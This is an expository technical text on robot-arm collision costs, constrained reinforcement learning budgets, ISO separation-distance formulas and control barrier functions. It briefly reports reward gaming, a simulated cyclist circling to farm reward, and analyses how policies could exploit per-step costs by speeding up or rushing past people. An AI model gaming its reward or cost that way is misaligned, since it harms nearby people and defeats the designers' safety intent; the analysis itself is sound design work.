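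Steep curves amplify measurement errors. If the true clearance is 1 cm and the camera measures 0.5 cm, the squared hinge rises from 0.64 to 0.81, while the inverse-distance potential rises from 8 to 40.5. Overlap causes worse problems because the clearance becomes negative. A logarithmic cost is undefined there, and the inverse-distance formula gives 18 at a depth of 1 cm but only 2 at 5 cm, so following its slope would drive the arm deeper into the obstacle. The logarithmic and inverse-distance costs therefore need a separate rule for overlap.

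A planner or controller that follows slopes needs the gradient with respect to the joint angles, which comes from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial q} = c'(h)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial q}$$

In the sphere-and-box example, the clearance was 1 cm and its gradient was (32, 12) cm per radian. The cost gradient is (−6.4, −2.4) with the linear hinge, about (−10, −4) with the squared hinge and (−640, −240) with the inverse-distance potential. All three point the same way because, for a single pair of bodies, the cost curve sets only the strength of the push. A smooth curve therefore cannot prevent the jumps in the closest points that made the arm chatter in the experiment by Bartelt and colleagues.

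### Two paths past the glass

Suppose an arm can pass the wine glass in two ways. On path A, its clearance at successive steps is 12, 8, 4, 1, 4, 8 and 12 cm. On path B, its clearance stays at 4 cm for ten steps. The totals below use a 5 cm margin.

| Cost curve | Path A | Path B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration indicator | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Margin indicator | 3 | 10 | A |
| Linear hinge | 1.2 | 2.0 | A |
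| Squared hinge | 0.72 | 0.40 | B |
| Inverse-distance potential | 8.06 | 0.31 | B |
| Logarithmic barrier | 2.06 | 2.23 | A |

Only three steps of path A are inside the margin, so its cost under the linear hinge is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.2, against 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 for path B. Squaring the hinge reverses the ranking, because it shrinks the small values proportionally more than the large one. Path A's cost becomes 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.72, and path B's becomes 10 × 0.04 = 0.40. For a hinge raised to a power p, path A has the higher cost when 0.8^p > 8 × 0.2^p, that is, when p > 1.5.

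The logarithmic barrier is infinite at contact, yet it gives a lower cost to the path that comes within 1 cm. It rises so slowly that path B would have the lower cost only if the other path's closest step were under about 0.84 cm. An unbounded cost can therefore still penalize ordinary near misses only lightly.

The margin, like the shape of the cost function, can change which path has the lower cost. If the designer widens the margin to 10 cm and keeps the squared hinge, path A costs 1.61 and path B costs 3.6, so path A again has the lower cost. Widening a margin for safety can therefore make the arm pass closer to the glass.

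The right ranking depends on the hazard. A glass stands still, so the main danger is that the arm is a centimetre from its estimated position, which makes path A riskier. A person's hand can move at any moment, so the risk grows with the time the arm spends nearby. If only the nearest approach matters, the designer can use the largest cost along the path instead of the total. With the linear hinge, this gives 0.8 for path A and 0.2 for path B.

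### What a budget permits

In constrained reinforcement learning, the same budget permits very different behaviour under the different curves. The table uses a budget of 1 and the 5 cm margin:

| Cost curve | Whole steps permitted at 4 cm | Closest approach permitted for a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration indicator | No limit | Any overlap |
| Margin indicator | 1 | Any overlap |
| Linear hinge | 5 | Contact |
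| Squared hinge | 25 | Contact |
| Inverse-distance potential | 32 | 2.1 cm |
| Logarithmic barrier | 4 | 1.8 cm |

These limits would apply to one attempt, whereas the budget applies to the average over many. The budget can still limit how often collisions happen. If later steps count in full, any attempt in which the arm overlaps an obstacle costs at least 1 with the indicators and both hinges, so an average cost of at most 0.05 means that at most 5 percent of attempts include an overlap. But the linear hinge assigns a cost of 0.2 to a single harmless step at 4 cm, so a budget tight enough to limit collisions also rules out most of the close work that a cluttered table requires.

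The inverse-distance potential does better here. In principle, a single overlap makes the average cost infinite, which exceeds any finite budget. But a training algorithm cannot average infinite numbers, so programmers cap the cost. With a cap of 100 and a budget of 1, at most 1 percent of attempts can include an overlap, while the arm may still spend 32 steps at 4 cm. The cap also makes the curve flat again below about 3 mm.

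It helps to state the budget in physical units. If the linear hinge is in centimetres and each step's cost is multiplied by the step's duration in seconds, the total is in centimetre-seconds. At ten steps per second, path B is 1 cm short of the margin for 1 second, or 1 centimetre-second. Path A is short by 1, 4 and 1 cm for a tenth of a second each, or 0.6 centimetre-seconds. If the duration is left out, raising the control rate from 10 to 20 steps per second doubles the cost of every path, which halves what the old budget permits.

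Reward designers often remove the units deliberately. In *RLMM-Flow*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2027) train a mobile robot with a weighted sum of five terms, including collision clearance, smoothness and joint limits. They rescale each term using statistics from their training data and clip it before adding, because the terms have different units and ranges. This keeps any one term from dominating the sum, but clipping can make the clearance term constant at close range, and the weight no longer corresponds to a fixed number of centimetres.

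### Several links and several hazards

The examples so far use one clearance per step. A real arm has several links near several objects, so a designer can either add up the costs of all the link-object pairs or use only the closest pair. Hao adds the costs of the two pillars, and CHOMP adds costs over points all along the arm's body. *CollisionIK* (2021), which describes a method for choosing an arm's pose at each instant, also uses a sum, because the minimum distance is not smooth.

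When a thin arm reaches between two glasses with 4 cm of clearance on each side, a cost based only on the closest glass again makes the push reverse suddenly at the halfway line. With a sum of squared hinges, the two pushes cancel at the centre and change gradually on either side, so the arm settles at the centre. With a sum of linear hinges, moving 1 cm to the left adds 0.2 for one glass and removes 0.2 for the other. The total stays at 0.4, so the arm can drift anywhere between 3 and 5 cm from either glass without changing the cost.

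A sum also depends on how the software divides the arm into pieces. If the forearm runs parallel to a shelf at 4 cm, a model with one capsule gives a linear-hinge cost of 0.2, and a model with five spheres gives 1.0. Improving the collision model can therefore push the same motion over a cost limit that it previously met. Averaging over the pieces avoids this but can obscure a single close point, since one point in a hundred at 1 cm adds only 0.008 to the average.

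*RMMI* (Marticorena, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) combines the approaches in a controller for an arm on a mobile base. The strength of the push comes from a squared hinge on the distance at the closest point, and its direction comes from a weighted average over all nearby points. The arm was modelled with 82 spheres, 2,358 points or 9,476 points, and a plain sum could differ between these models by a factor of about a hundred in the same posture. The controller used the cost in addition to hard limits on clearance. In 1,000 simulated reaches into a bookshelf or across a table, adding the cost raised the success rate of the most detailed model from 75.5 to 88.5 percent. There were no collisions with or without the cost, so the gain presumably came from arms that no longer got stuck against a limit.

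Adding the costs of all hazards together also lets a policy make up for passing close to a hand by keeping well away from a glass, because both count toward the same total. Separate costs with separate budgets prevent this.

### The incentive to hurry

Training code usually adds the cost once per control step, so an arm that moves faster along the same path accumulates less cost. Suppose path B is 20 cm long and the arm covers it in ten steps of 2 cm. At twice the speed it needs five steps, and the linear-hinge cost falls from 2.0 to 1.0, even though the arm passes just as close to the glass and has four times the kinetic energy. If the budget is 1, a policy that was over the limit can meet it just by speeding up.

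When the arm moves fast, its closest approach can also fall between control steps, so the cost misses it. On path A at double speed, the distances at the control steps are either 12, 4, 4 and 12 cm or 8, 1 and 8 cm, depending on the starting point. The total cost is 0.4 in the first case, which misses the 1 cm pass, and 0.8 in the second. *cuRoboV2* (2026) describes a motion planner that runs on graphics processors and reduces this problem by approximately checking the volume the arm sweeps between time steps.

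The speed factor in CHOMP's objective removes this incentive. Ratliff and colleagues apply it separately to every point of the arm's body:

$$f_{\text{obs}} = \int_0^1 \int_B c\big(x(q(t),u)\big)\, \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\,x(q(t),u) \right\rVert \, du\, dt$$

Here B is the set of points that make up the arm's body, u is one of them, and x(q, u) is its position in the workspace when the arm is in configuration q. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so each point's penalty adds up per centimetre travelled, regardless of timing. On a computer, each step adds the average of the penalties at its two ends times the distance between them. For path B, ten steps of 0.2 × 2 cm at the slow speed and five steps of 0.2 × 4 cm at the fast speed both total 4.

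The same property shows up in the gradient. For each body point the planner works with

$$\left(I - \hat v \hat v^{\top}\right)\nabla c \; - \; c\,\kappa$$

where v̂ is the unit vector in the direction of motion and κ is the curvature vector, which points toward the inside of a bend. The first part removes whatever component of the penalty's gradient lies along the direction of motion. The planner can shift the path sideways, away from the glass, but the obstacle cost gives it no reason to move the arm along the path sooner or later. The second part straightens bends where the penalty is high, because a longer route through a costly region costs more.

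Ratliff and colleagues measure the distance travelled in the workspace, whereas an earlier formulation measured it in joint angles. They report that this change substantially improved performance in practice.

The speed factor is still used, though not always for the original reason. *cuRoboV2* keeps it and explains that scaling the gradients by velocity helps a path escape collision faster.

With the speed factor, slowing down near a person does not reduce the total cost. An arm that stops 1 cm from someone's hand has zero speed, so it adds no cost however long it stays. Backing out to 5 cm would add 1.6 with the linear hinge, so staying beside the hand minimizes the cost. A per-step cost would add 0.8 for every step of waiting. This weakness of the speed factor matters more in training than in planning, because a planned path must at least end at the goal.

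When the obstacle is a moving hand, the cost at a given place also depends on when the arm gets there. *Space-Time Functional Gradient Optimization for Motion Planning* notes that CHOMP-type planners have trouble with costs that depend explicitly on time, and presents T-CHOMP, a version that adjusts the timing together with the route.

The cost used by Hurova and colleagues combines the penetration indicator with a term that penalises the arm when its clearance shrinks by more than a fraction γ in one step. If γ is 0.25, a clearance of 8 cm may fall to 6 cm without penalty. On path A it falls to 4 cm, which adds 2 to the cost, and the total for the path is 5. Path B has zero cost because its clearance never shrinks. Taking path A at half speed, with one extra step midway between each consecutive pair, lowers the cost from 5 to about 1.9, so this term favours slower motion.

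### Penalties and reward shaping

A distance penalty is meant to change which policy is best. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a direct reach takes 10 steps with three of them 1 cm from the glass, and a detour takes 12 steps and never enters the margin. Without a penalty, the direct reach is better because it scores −10 and the detour scores −12. The linear hinge lowers the direct reach's score to −12.4 and leaves the detour's unchanged, so the detour becomes the better policy.

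Reinforcement learning also uses potentials in reward shaping, which is easily confused with their use here. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner, and it can go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on every lap.

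Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward the difference

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is now the discount factor, the number by which each later step counts less. The best policy with this addition is the same as the best policy without it. To see why, consider the highest total reward that the learner can get after taking a given action in state s. The addition lowers this total by Φ(s), whichever action it is, so the best action remains the best. (Without discounting, Φ must be zero in the final state.) Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

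If Φ is minus the linear hinge and there is no discounting, the arm on path A loses 0.2 and then 0.6 as it moves from 8 to 4 to 1 cm. It gains 0.6 and then 0.2 as it moves away again, so the total is zero. The gains and losses also cancel on the direct reach, which still scores higher than the detour, −10 to −12. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* state the same result for costs, so a budget on such differences would constrain only where the arm starts and finishes.

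Hao makes this distinction explicitly. Its penalty comes from an artificial potential field, but the arm incurs the full value at every step, so the penalty is not potential-based shaping and the guarantee of an unchanged policy does not apply. At 4 cm from a pillar, halfway into the margin, the penalty is 0.375 per step, more than seven times the fixed step penalty of 0.05. A designer can also combine a penalty that makes clearance worthwhile with a shaping term that helps the policy learn the detour sooner.

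## How much distance does a moving arm need from a moving person?

The margins so far have been fixed lengths, such as 5 cm around a glass. The margin around a person has to depend on speed, because an arm takes time to stop and the person may keep walking toward it in the meantime. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* describes this margin, the protective separation distance, as the minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before it collides with someone. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the gap between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops when the gap becomes too short for its current speed.

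### Adding up the distance

The usual formula comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification better known by its number, ISO/TS 15066. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as

$$S_p(t_0) = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

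where t₀ is the present moment. The distance is therefore dynamic: software can recalculate it as the arm speeds up or slows down.

Suppose an arm moves at 1.0 m/s toward a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers assume when the person's speed isn't measured. The sensors, computer and brakes together need a reaction time T_r of 0.1 s. The arm keeps its full speed v_r during this time and travels S_r = v_r T_r, or 10 cm.

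Then it brakes at a constant a = 3.33 m/s². Stopping takes T_s = v_r/a, or 0.30 s. The arm's average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so its braking distance is S_s = v_r²/(2a), or 15 cm.

The person keeps walking at speed v_h for the whole 0.4 s and covers S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s), or 64 cm.

The other three terms don't depend on speed. C is the intrusion distance, how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's. In the example, the three terms add up to 20 cm.

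| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 64.0 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Arm's travel while reacting, S_r | 10.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Arm's braking distance, S_s | 15.0 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 20.0 cm | 20.0 cm |
| Total | about 1.09 m | about 0.51 m |

The person's walking makes up more than half of both totals. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s shortens the required distance by 58 cm, 36 cm of which comes from giving the person less time to walk. The person also keeps walking during the reaction time. With the arm moving at 1.0 m/s, the gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm. If a heavy load halves the deceleration, the total rises to 1.72 m.

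The inputs also have to be consistent with each other. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a common industrial arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person. The example assumes a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a braking distance of 5 cm. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, which would increase the result to about 0.44 m. The example also assumes a reaction time of 4 ms, or two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves almost no time for a sensor to detect a person.

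*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate a walking robot's stopping time, because it depends on the robot's balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. Engineers can only measure many stops and use the longest time.

### The speed that a distance permits

A monitoring system usually needs the formula the other way round, since it measures the distance and has to limit the speed. Let A be the sum of the three allowances and d the measured distance. Setting S_p equal to d gives a quadratic equation in the arm's speed, with the solution

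$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d-A)} \; - \; aT_r - v_h$$

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression as the classical rule. The table applies it to the example, first with the assumed walking speed and then with a person the sensors measure as standing still.

| Distance | Permitted speed, person walking at 1.6 m/s | Permitted speed, person standing still |
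|---|---|---|
| 0.36 m | 0 | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s | 1.12 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s | 1.69 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
| 2.00 m | 1.90 m/s | 3.15 m/s |

If the person is walking, the arm has to stand still at any distance up to 36 cm, because the person could cover 16 cm during the reaction time and the allowances add another 20 cm. Relying on the last column is risky, since a person standing still can start walking at any moment.

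Many factories replace the curve with steps. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the common three-zone arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows down when they are in the middle zone, and stops when they are in the inner zone. Steps are easy to check, but they slow the arm more than necessary at some distances, because the reduced speed has to be safe at the middle zone's inner edge. If that zone runs from 0.51 to 1.09 m, the arm moves at 0.25 m/s throughout, even at 0.80 m, where the formula permits 0.65 m/s.

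### What the current standards require

ISO/TS 15066 is still in print, but ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since June 2025. Most of its requirements are now in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2. Annex L of that standard covers the separation distance for speed and separation monitoring. The annex is normative, so anyone who uses this mode and claims to follow the standard has to comply with it.

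The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on what the robot is doing, and a small hot bolt can be more dangerous to carry than a large box of paper tissues. The standard covers workplaces that are closed to the public and whose operators are working adults. It doesn't cover a robot in a home kitchen, although the stopping calculations are the same there.

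A second standard, ISO 13855, sets the distance between a machine and the light curtains or scanners that guard it. The previous edition used S = K·T + C, where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time the system needs to stop the hazard, and C is the intrusion distance. The new edition, published in Germany in October 2025, splits up the last term:

$$S = K \cdot T + D + Z$$

*3D detection zone* (2026), published by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the change. D is how far a person can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor reacts. Z combines the supplements, including one for uncertainty in the machine's position and another for weakening brakes on moving machinery such as a vehicle. These additions matter when the hazard itself moves. The standard still has no specific rules for placing camera-monitored 3D zones,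 so DGUV adapted existing rules.

Its worked example uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a stopping time of 0.3 s and a position uncertainty of 5 cm. A sensor that detects objects as thin as 55 mm can detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through unnoticed. D is then 39 cm, and the required distance is 0.97 m. A sensor that only detects objects at least 70 mm thick can miss the whole arm, which raises D to 85 cm and the required distance to 1.45 m.

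Given these figures, the 20 cm allowance in the running example seems optimistic. With the finer of the two sensors, the allowances would total about 49 cm, and an arm moving at 1.0 m/s would need 1.38 m instead of 1.09 m.

DGUV also reports tests of the assumptions about how people move. In one, twenty volunteers worked beside a simulated robot in mixed reality, and their movements confirmed the assumed speeds of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for reaching. In another, 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over could crawl under a detection zone 30 cm above the floor, but only one could get under a zone at 20 cm.

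### Fixed planes in the robot's controller

Industrial arms can also have keep-out zones that don't involve detecting people. The oldest method is mechanical. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes stops fitted to the robot that restrict its joints and so reduce its working space. Modern controllers do much the same in software. An engineer enters a plane, for example along the edge of a walkway. The controller calculates the position of the arm and its tool from the joint angles, and stops the arm if a monitored part crosses the plane. ABB sells this kind of function as SafeMove and FANUC as Dual Check Safety.

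These space limits are certified, which means the manufacturer has shown that the sensors, software and brakes involved rarely fail in a dangerous way. They work the same whether a fixed program or a neural network is moving the arm. A bad camera image can't make them fail, but they also don't account for where people are.

The plane has to be some distance in front of whatever it protects, because the arm needs room to stop. If the controller reacts only when the arm crosses the plane, the arm in the example travels another 25 cm before stopping from 1.0 m/s, or a little over 3 cm from 0.25 m/s. A low speed limit near the plane therefore lets the plane be much closer to what it protects.

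A written instruction to a language model gives less assurance than a certified limit, which stops the arm whatever the model outputs. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a humanoid robot, and puts rules based on ISO 10218-2 into the model's instructions. One rule limits the robot to 30 percent speed when a person is within 1 m, and another sets a workspace boundary. The rules are precise, but the model still has to follow them every time.

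### What fixed and adjustable zones cost in production

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much time a working production line loses when a robot has to keep its distance from people. Their unfenced, two-armed robot soldered cables to electric motors, and workers came over every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload parts. The team recorded the production of ten motors, then replayed the recordings with different safety rules and added up the lost time.

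| Safety rule | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Stop if anything comes within 20 cm of the table | 23% |
| Stop zones around each link that grow with its speed | 11% |
| A neural network that detects objects in a slow zone and a stop zone | 9% |

The second rule uses the ISO formula, but with parameters that make the zones almost constant. Kim and colleagues list a stopping time of 0.01 s and a braking distance of 5 mm. With their other values, the radius of the zone around a link grows from about 49 cm at rest to 59 cm at 1.0 m/s. The same increase in speed adds 73 cm in the running example. Stopping in 0.01 s, even from 0.25 m/s, would take a deceleration of 25 m/s², more than seven times the example's. With more ordinary brakes, the 11 percent would probably be higher.

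The third rule had the lowest cost partly because it allows some contact. In the slow zone the robot kept moving at 70 percent of its normal speed, which Kim and colleagues justified by calculating the kinetic energy of a collision. The highest value was 0.295 joules, below the limit of 0.49 for a hand but well above the limit of 0.11 for a face. Meeting the face limit would require slowing to about 43 percent of normal speed. The researchers considered contact with the head unlikely because the arms worked below head height. They describe the monitor as an uncertified research prototype.

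A fixed zone can be improved without making it adjustable. For *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) filmed two factory cells over several shifts to see where people walked. The robot must be able to stop within the zone, so a larger zone lets it move faster, but people who are only passing by then trigger more stops. Their software replays the recorded walking routes against several possible zones and picks the one that loses the least time.

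In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. With the running example's parameters, shortening the distance by this much would lower the permitted speed from about 1.67 to 1.37 m/s. Productivity still rose by 9 percent on average across the two cells, presumably because the robots stopped less often. Two cells are a small sample, and confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing the full data.

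Laboratory results are more impressive. Bajrami and colleagues cite 2022 work by Scalera and colleagues in which a robot continuously recalculated its safety zones and its quickest way to stop. This cut total task time by up to 60.8 percent compared with a static version of the ISO rule, and by up to 26.5 percent compared with another dynamic method. The tests assumed that the system always knew where the person was, which is hard to achieve on a factory floor.

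### Does the worst case stop useful work?

The main objection to the formula is that it assumes an unlikely combination of events, in which the person walks straight at the robot at full speed without reacting and the robot detects the person as late as possible. In a German survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75 percent of the companies that install robots said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

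In an experiment by Parma and colleagues, a simulated arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near recorded human movements. Under the classical speed rule, the arm averaged 15 percent of its intended speed and finished 41 laps, or about one every six minutes. With another controller, which predicted the person's movement, it finished 994 laps.

The second controller could also steer the arm around the person, while the first could only slow it down on a fixed path, so prediction alone doesn't explain this difference. Steering took the arm far from its path, where it might have hit something else. A third version limited how far the arm could stray and reduced the average path error by 63 percent.

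The controller uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the robot started an emergency stop now. Parma and colleagues write the result as a control barrier function. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop. A fixed 25 cm allowance and 500 updates per second are meant to cover the error, but the prediction could still fail if someone suddenly lunges forward.

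Accounting for the arm's direction is a safer way to reduce the required distance, though the reduction is smaller. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s, at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between it and the person, approaches at only 0.5 m/s. The person can still walk 64 cm in the 0.4 s the arm needs to react and stop. But if the arm won't turn toward the person while braking, its travel toward them halves to 12.5 cm, and the required distance falls from 1.09 to about 0.97 m. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this idea to choose paths. Its planner calculates the speed toward the person for each of several points on the robot, deliberately overestimates it, and penalises paths on which the robot would break the separation rule.

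The required distance can also differ between links. If the gripper approaches at 1.0 m/s and the elbow at 0.25 m/s, and both take 0.30 s to brake, the gripper needs 1.09 m but the elbow only about 0.90 m, so a person can safely stand closer to the elbow. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) sets a distance for each pair of robot part and body part. In one test, a small humanoid robot had to stop when its hand came within 26 cm of a person's wrist or 21 cm of their nose. Other tests used separate distances for the head and for an imitation sharp tool. These distinctions seem sensible because a knife near someone's face needs more space than a padded elbow near their hip.

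A safety system can also keep the worst-case assumption and check it more often. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the person could reach, and everywhere the robot could be, before the robot stops. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot can continue. Some robots can keep working this way with a person only about 20 cm away if the system measures the person's pose continuously. These methods don't need to predict the person's intentions, but the limits they assume on human speed have to be right.

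### Turning the shortfall into a training cost

The formula also gives a natural cost for reinforcement learning. If d is the measured distance, the shortfall is

$$c = \max\big(0,\; S_p(v_r) - d\big)$$

This cost is the linear hinge with a margin that depends on speed. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs 1.09 m, so at 0.80 m from the person it is 0.29 m short. At 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.69 m, so the cost is zero. Slowing down therefore lowers the cost, which it did not do with the usual per-step cost or with CHOMP's speed factor.

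A problem arises at close range. Suppose the arm travels 1 m while staying a constant distance from a person, and the cost uses the arm's full speed, whatever its direction. The table gives the total cost of the pass, with each step's cost multiplied by its duration. The last column uses a different cost, the square of the amount by which the arm exceeds its permitted speed.

| Arm's speed | Shortfall cost at 0.80 m | Shortfall cost at 0.20 m | Squared excess speed at 0.20 m |
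|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.66 | 0.96 | 2.0 |

At 0.80 m, the shortfall cost works as intended. At 0.20 m, it is lowest at about 1 m/s, so a policy could learn to rush past a person who is very close. The permitted speed there is zero, so slowing down can't remove the shortfall, but a quick pass ends it sooner. The squared excess speed is always lower for a slower pass. It is also zero when the arm stands still, whereas the shortfall cost penalises a stationary arm whenever somebody walks up to it. The squared excess speed therefore looks like the better choice for training, perhaps with a small separate cost for staying near people.

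Neither version would make a policy comply with the ISO standards, because the separation rule applies at every moment and a training budget limits only an average. The robot would still need a certified stop, but a policy trained this way should trigger it less often, which could recover some of the lost production time.

No published study appears to have trained an arm's movements on this shortfall, although several come close. Some measure it without using it for training. Marvel (2013), in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*, proposed grading a separation failure by how much of the protected volume the intruding body occupies. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reports how long an arm stays closer to a person than the protective distance, which amounts to a margin indicator whose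 margin comes from the ISO formula. Because the working area is small, it assumes that the person moves at only 0.8 m/s, which halves the largest term in the formula.

*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses constrained reinforcement learning with separate costs for distance and speed. In its protective mode, the policy incurs a cost of 1 when a corner of the box around the tool comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle, and another cost of 1 when the end of the arm moves faster than 0.5 m/s. The policy therefore incurs no cost when the arm passes 3 cm from a hand at 0.4 m/s, but it does when the arm moves at 0.6 m/s in an empty room.

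The closest match is a method for choosing tasks, described in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025). A neural network predicts how much the safety system would slow the robot during each available task, and the robot picks the task with the smallest expected slowdown. For instance, it might fetch a box from the left while the person is working on the right. In a pick-and-package test, this significantly reduced cycle time. The safety system controlled the robot's speed throughout, and the network didn't have to be given the system's rules because it learned from the slowdowns themselves.

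## How do distance costs relate to control barrier functions?

A distance cost adds up over a whole attempt, and training keeps the average total low. A control barrier function (CBF) uses the same distance to limit how fast the arm may approach the glass at each moment, and the limit drops as the arm gets closer. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents the method with cars in mind, and the method is now a common basis for safety filters on robot arms.

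### A speed limit that tightens with distance

From here on, h is the clearance minus the safety margin. (In earlier sections it was the clearance alone.) With a 5 cm margin, an arm 8 cm from the glass has h = 3 cm. The safe set contains every configuration with h ≥ 0, and the barrier condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where the designer chooses α, a positive number per second. Take α = 10. At h = 3 cm, the gap may shrink by at most 30 cm per second, so the arm may approach at up to 0.30 m/s. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s, a safety filter cuts the command to 0.30. At h = 1 cm the limit is 0.10 m/s, and at h = 0 the arm may not approach at all. It may move away from the glass, or parallel to its surface, at any speed.

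An arm that starts in the safe set and obeys this condition stays there, a property that control theorists call forward invariance. The proof is short. Multiply h by e^{αt} and differentiate. The result is e^{αt}(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never falls below its starting value:

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

The right-hand side is never negative if h(0) isn't. An arm that starts at h = 3 cm and approaches as fast as the condition allows has 1.1 cm left after 0.1 s and 0.4 cm after 0.2 s. It keeps approaching the edge of the margin without crossing it.

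*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a system stays in a set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere on the set's boundary. That condition doesn't restrict the arm until it reaches the edge. Some later methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is too strict because the arm could then never move closer to the glass. Lowering the bound from 0 to −αh lets the arm approach while it still has room.

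The condition also applies when the arm is already too close. At h = −2 cm, the right-hand side is +0.20 m/s, so the arm must back away at least that fast.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Most commands already satisfy the condition, and the filter should leave those alone. For the others it looks for the nearest acceptable command:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v} \; \lVert v - v_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$$

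Here v is the list of joint speeds, v_des is the policy's command, and ∇h is the gradient of h with respect to the joint angles. Because the objective is a sum of squares and the constraint is linear in v, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With only one constraint there is a formula. If the command breaks the condition, the filter adds

$$\frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v_{\text{des}}}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2} \, \nabla h$$

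The earlier sphere-and-box example had a clearance of 1 cm and a gradient of (32, 12) cm per radian. With the margin set to zero, h is also 1 cm. If the policy turns the base joint clockwise at 1 radian per second and keeps the elbow still, the gap would close at 32 cm/s, which exceeds the limit of 10 cm/s. The formula changes the command from (−1, 0) to about (−0.40, 0.23), so the base joint slows down and the elbow turns to carry the arm away from the box. Using both joints takes a smaller total change than slowing the base joint alone.

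A real scene needs one constraint for each pair of a link and a nearby object. In the fryer kitchen, Singletary and colleagues used such a program to correct stored trajectories whenever a basket had moved, instead of planning new ones. None of the 100 runs on the real arm had a collision. Correcting a whole movement took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for replanning with TrajOpt, a standard motion planner. Hu and colleagues' filter for VLA policies solves the same kind of program for the end of the arm.

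### When the arm can't brake hard enough

The limit αh doesn't depend on how hard the arm can brake. Suppose the arm can brake at up to 3.33 m/s², as in the previous section, and is at h = 5 cm, approaching at the permitted 0.5 m/s. To stay within the limit, its speed has to fall in proportion to h, which requires a deceleration of α²h, or 5 m/s². The arm can't brake that hard. Even with full braking, it is still moving at 0.43 m/s when h reaches 4 cm, where the limit is 0.40 m/s. The condition fails even though the arm is in no danger, since it needs 3.75 cm to stop and has 5 cm.

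Farther from the glass, the speed limit is too loose. At h = 10 cm it permits 1.0 m/s, but the arm needs 15 cm to stop from that speed, so it would use up the whole 5 cm margin and come to rest against the glass.

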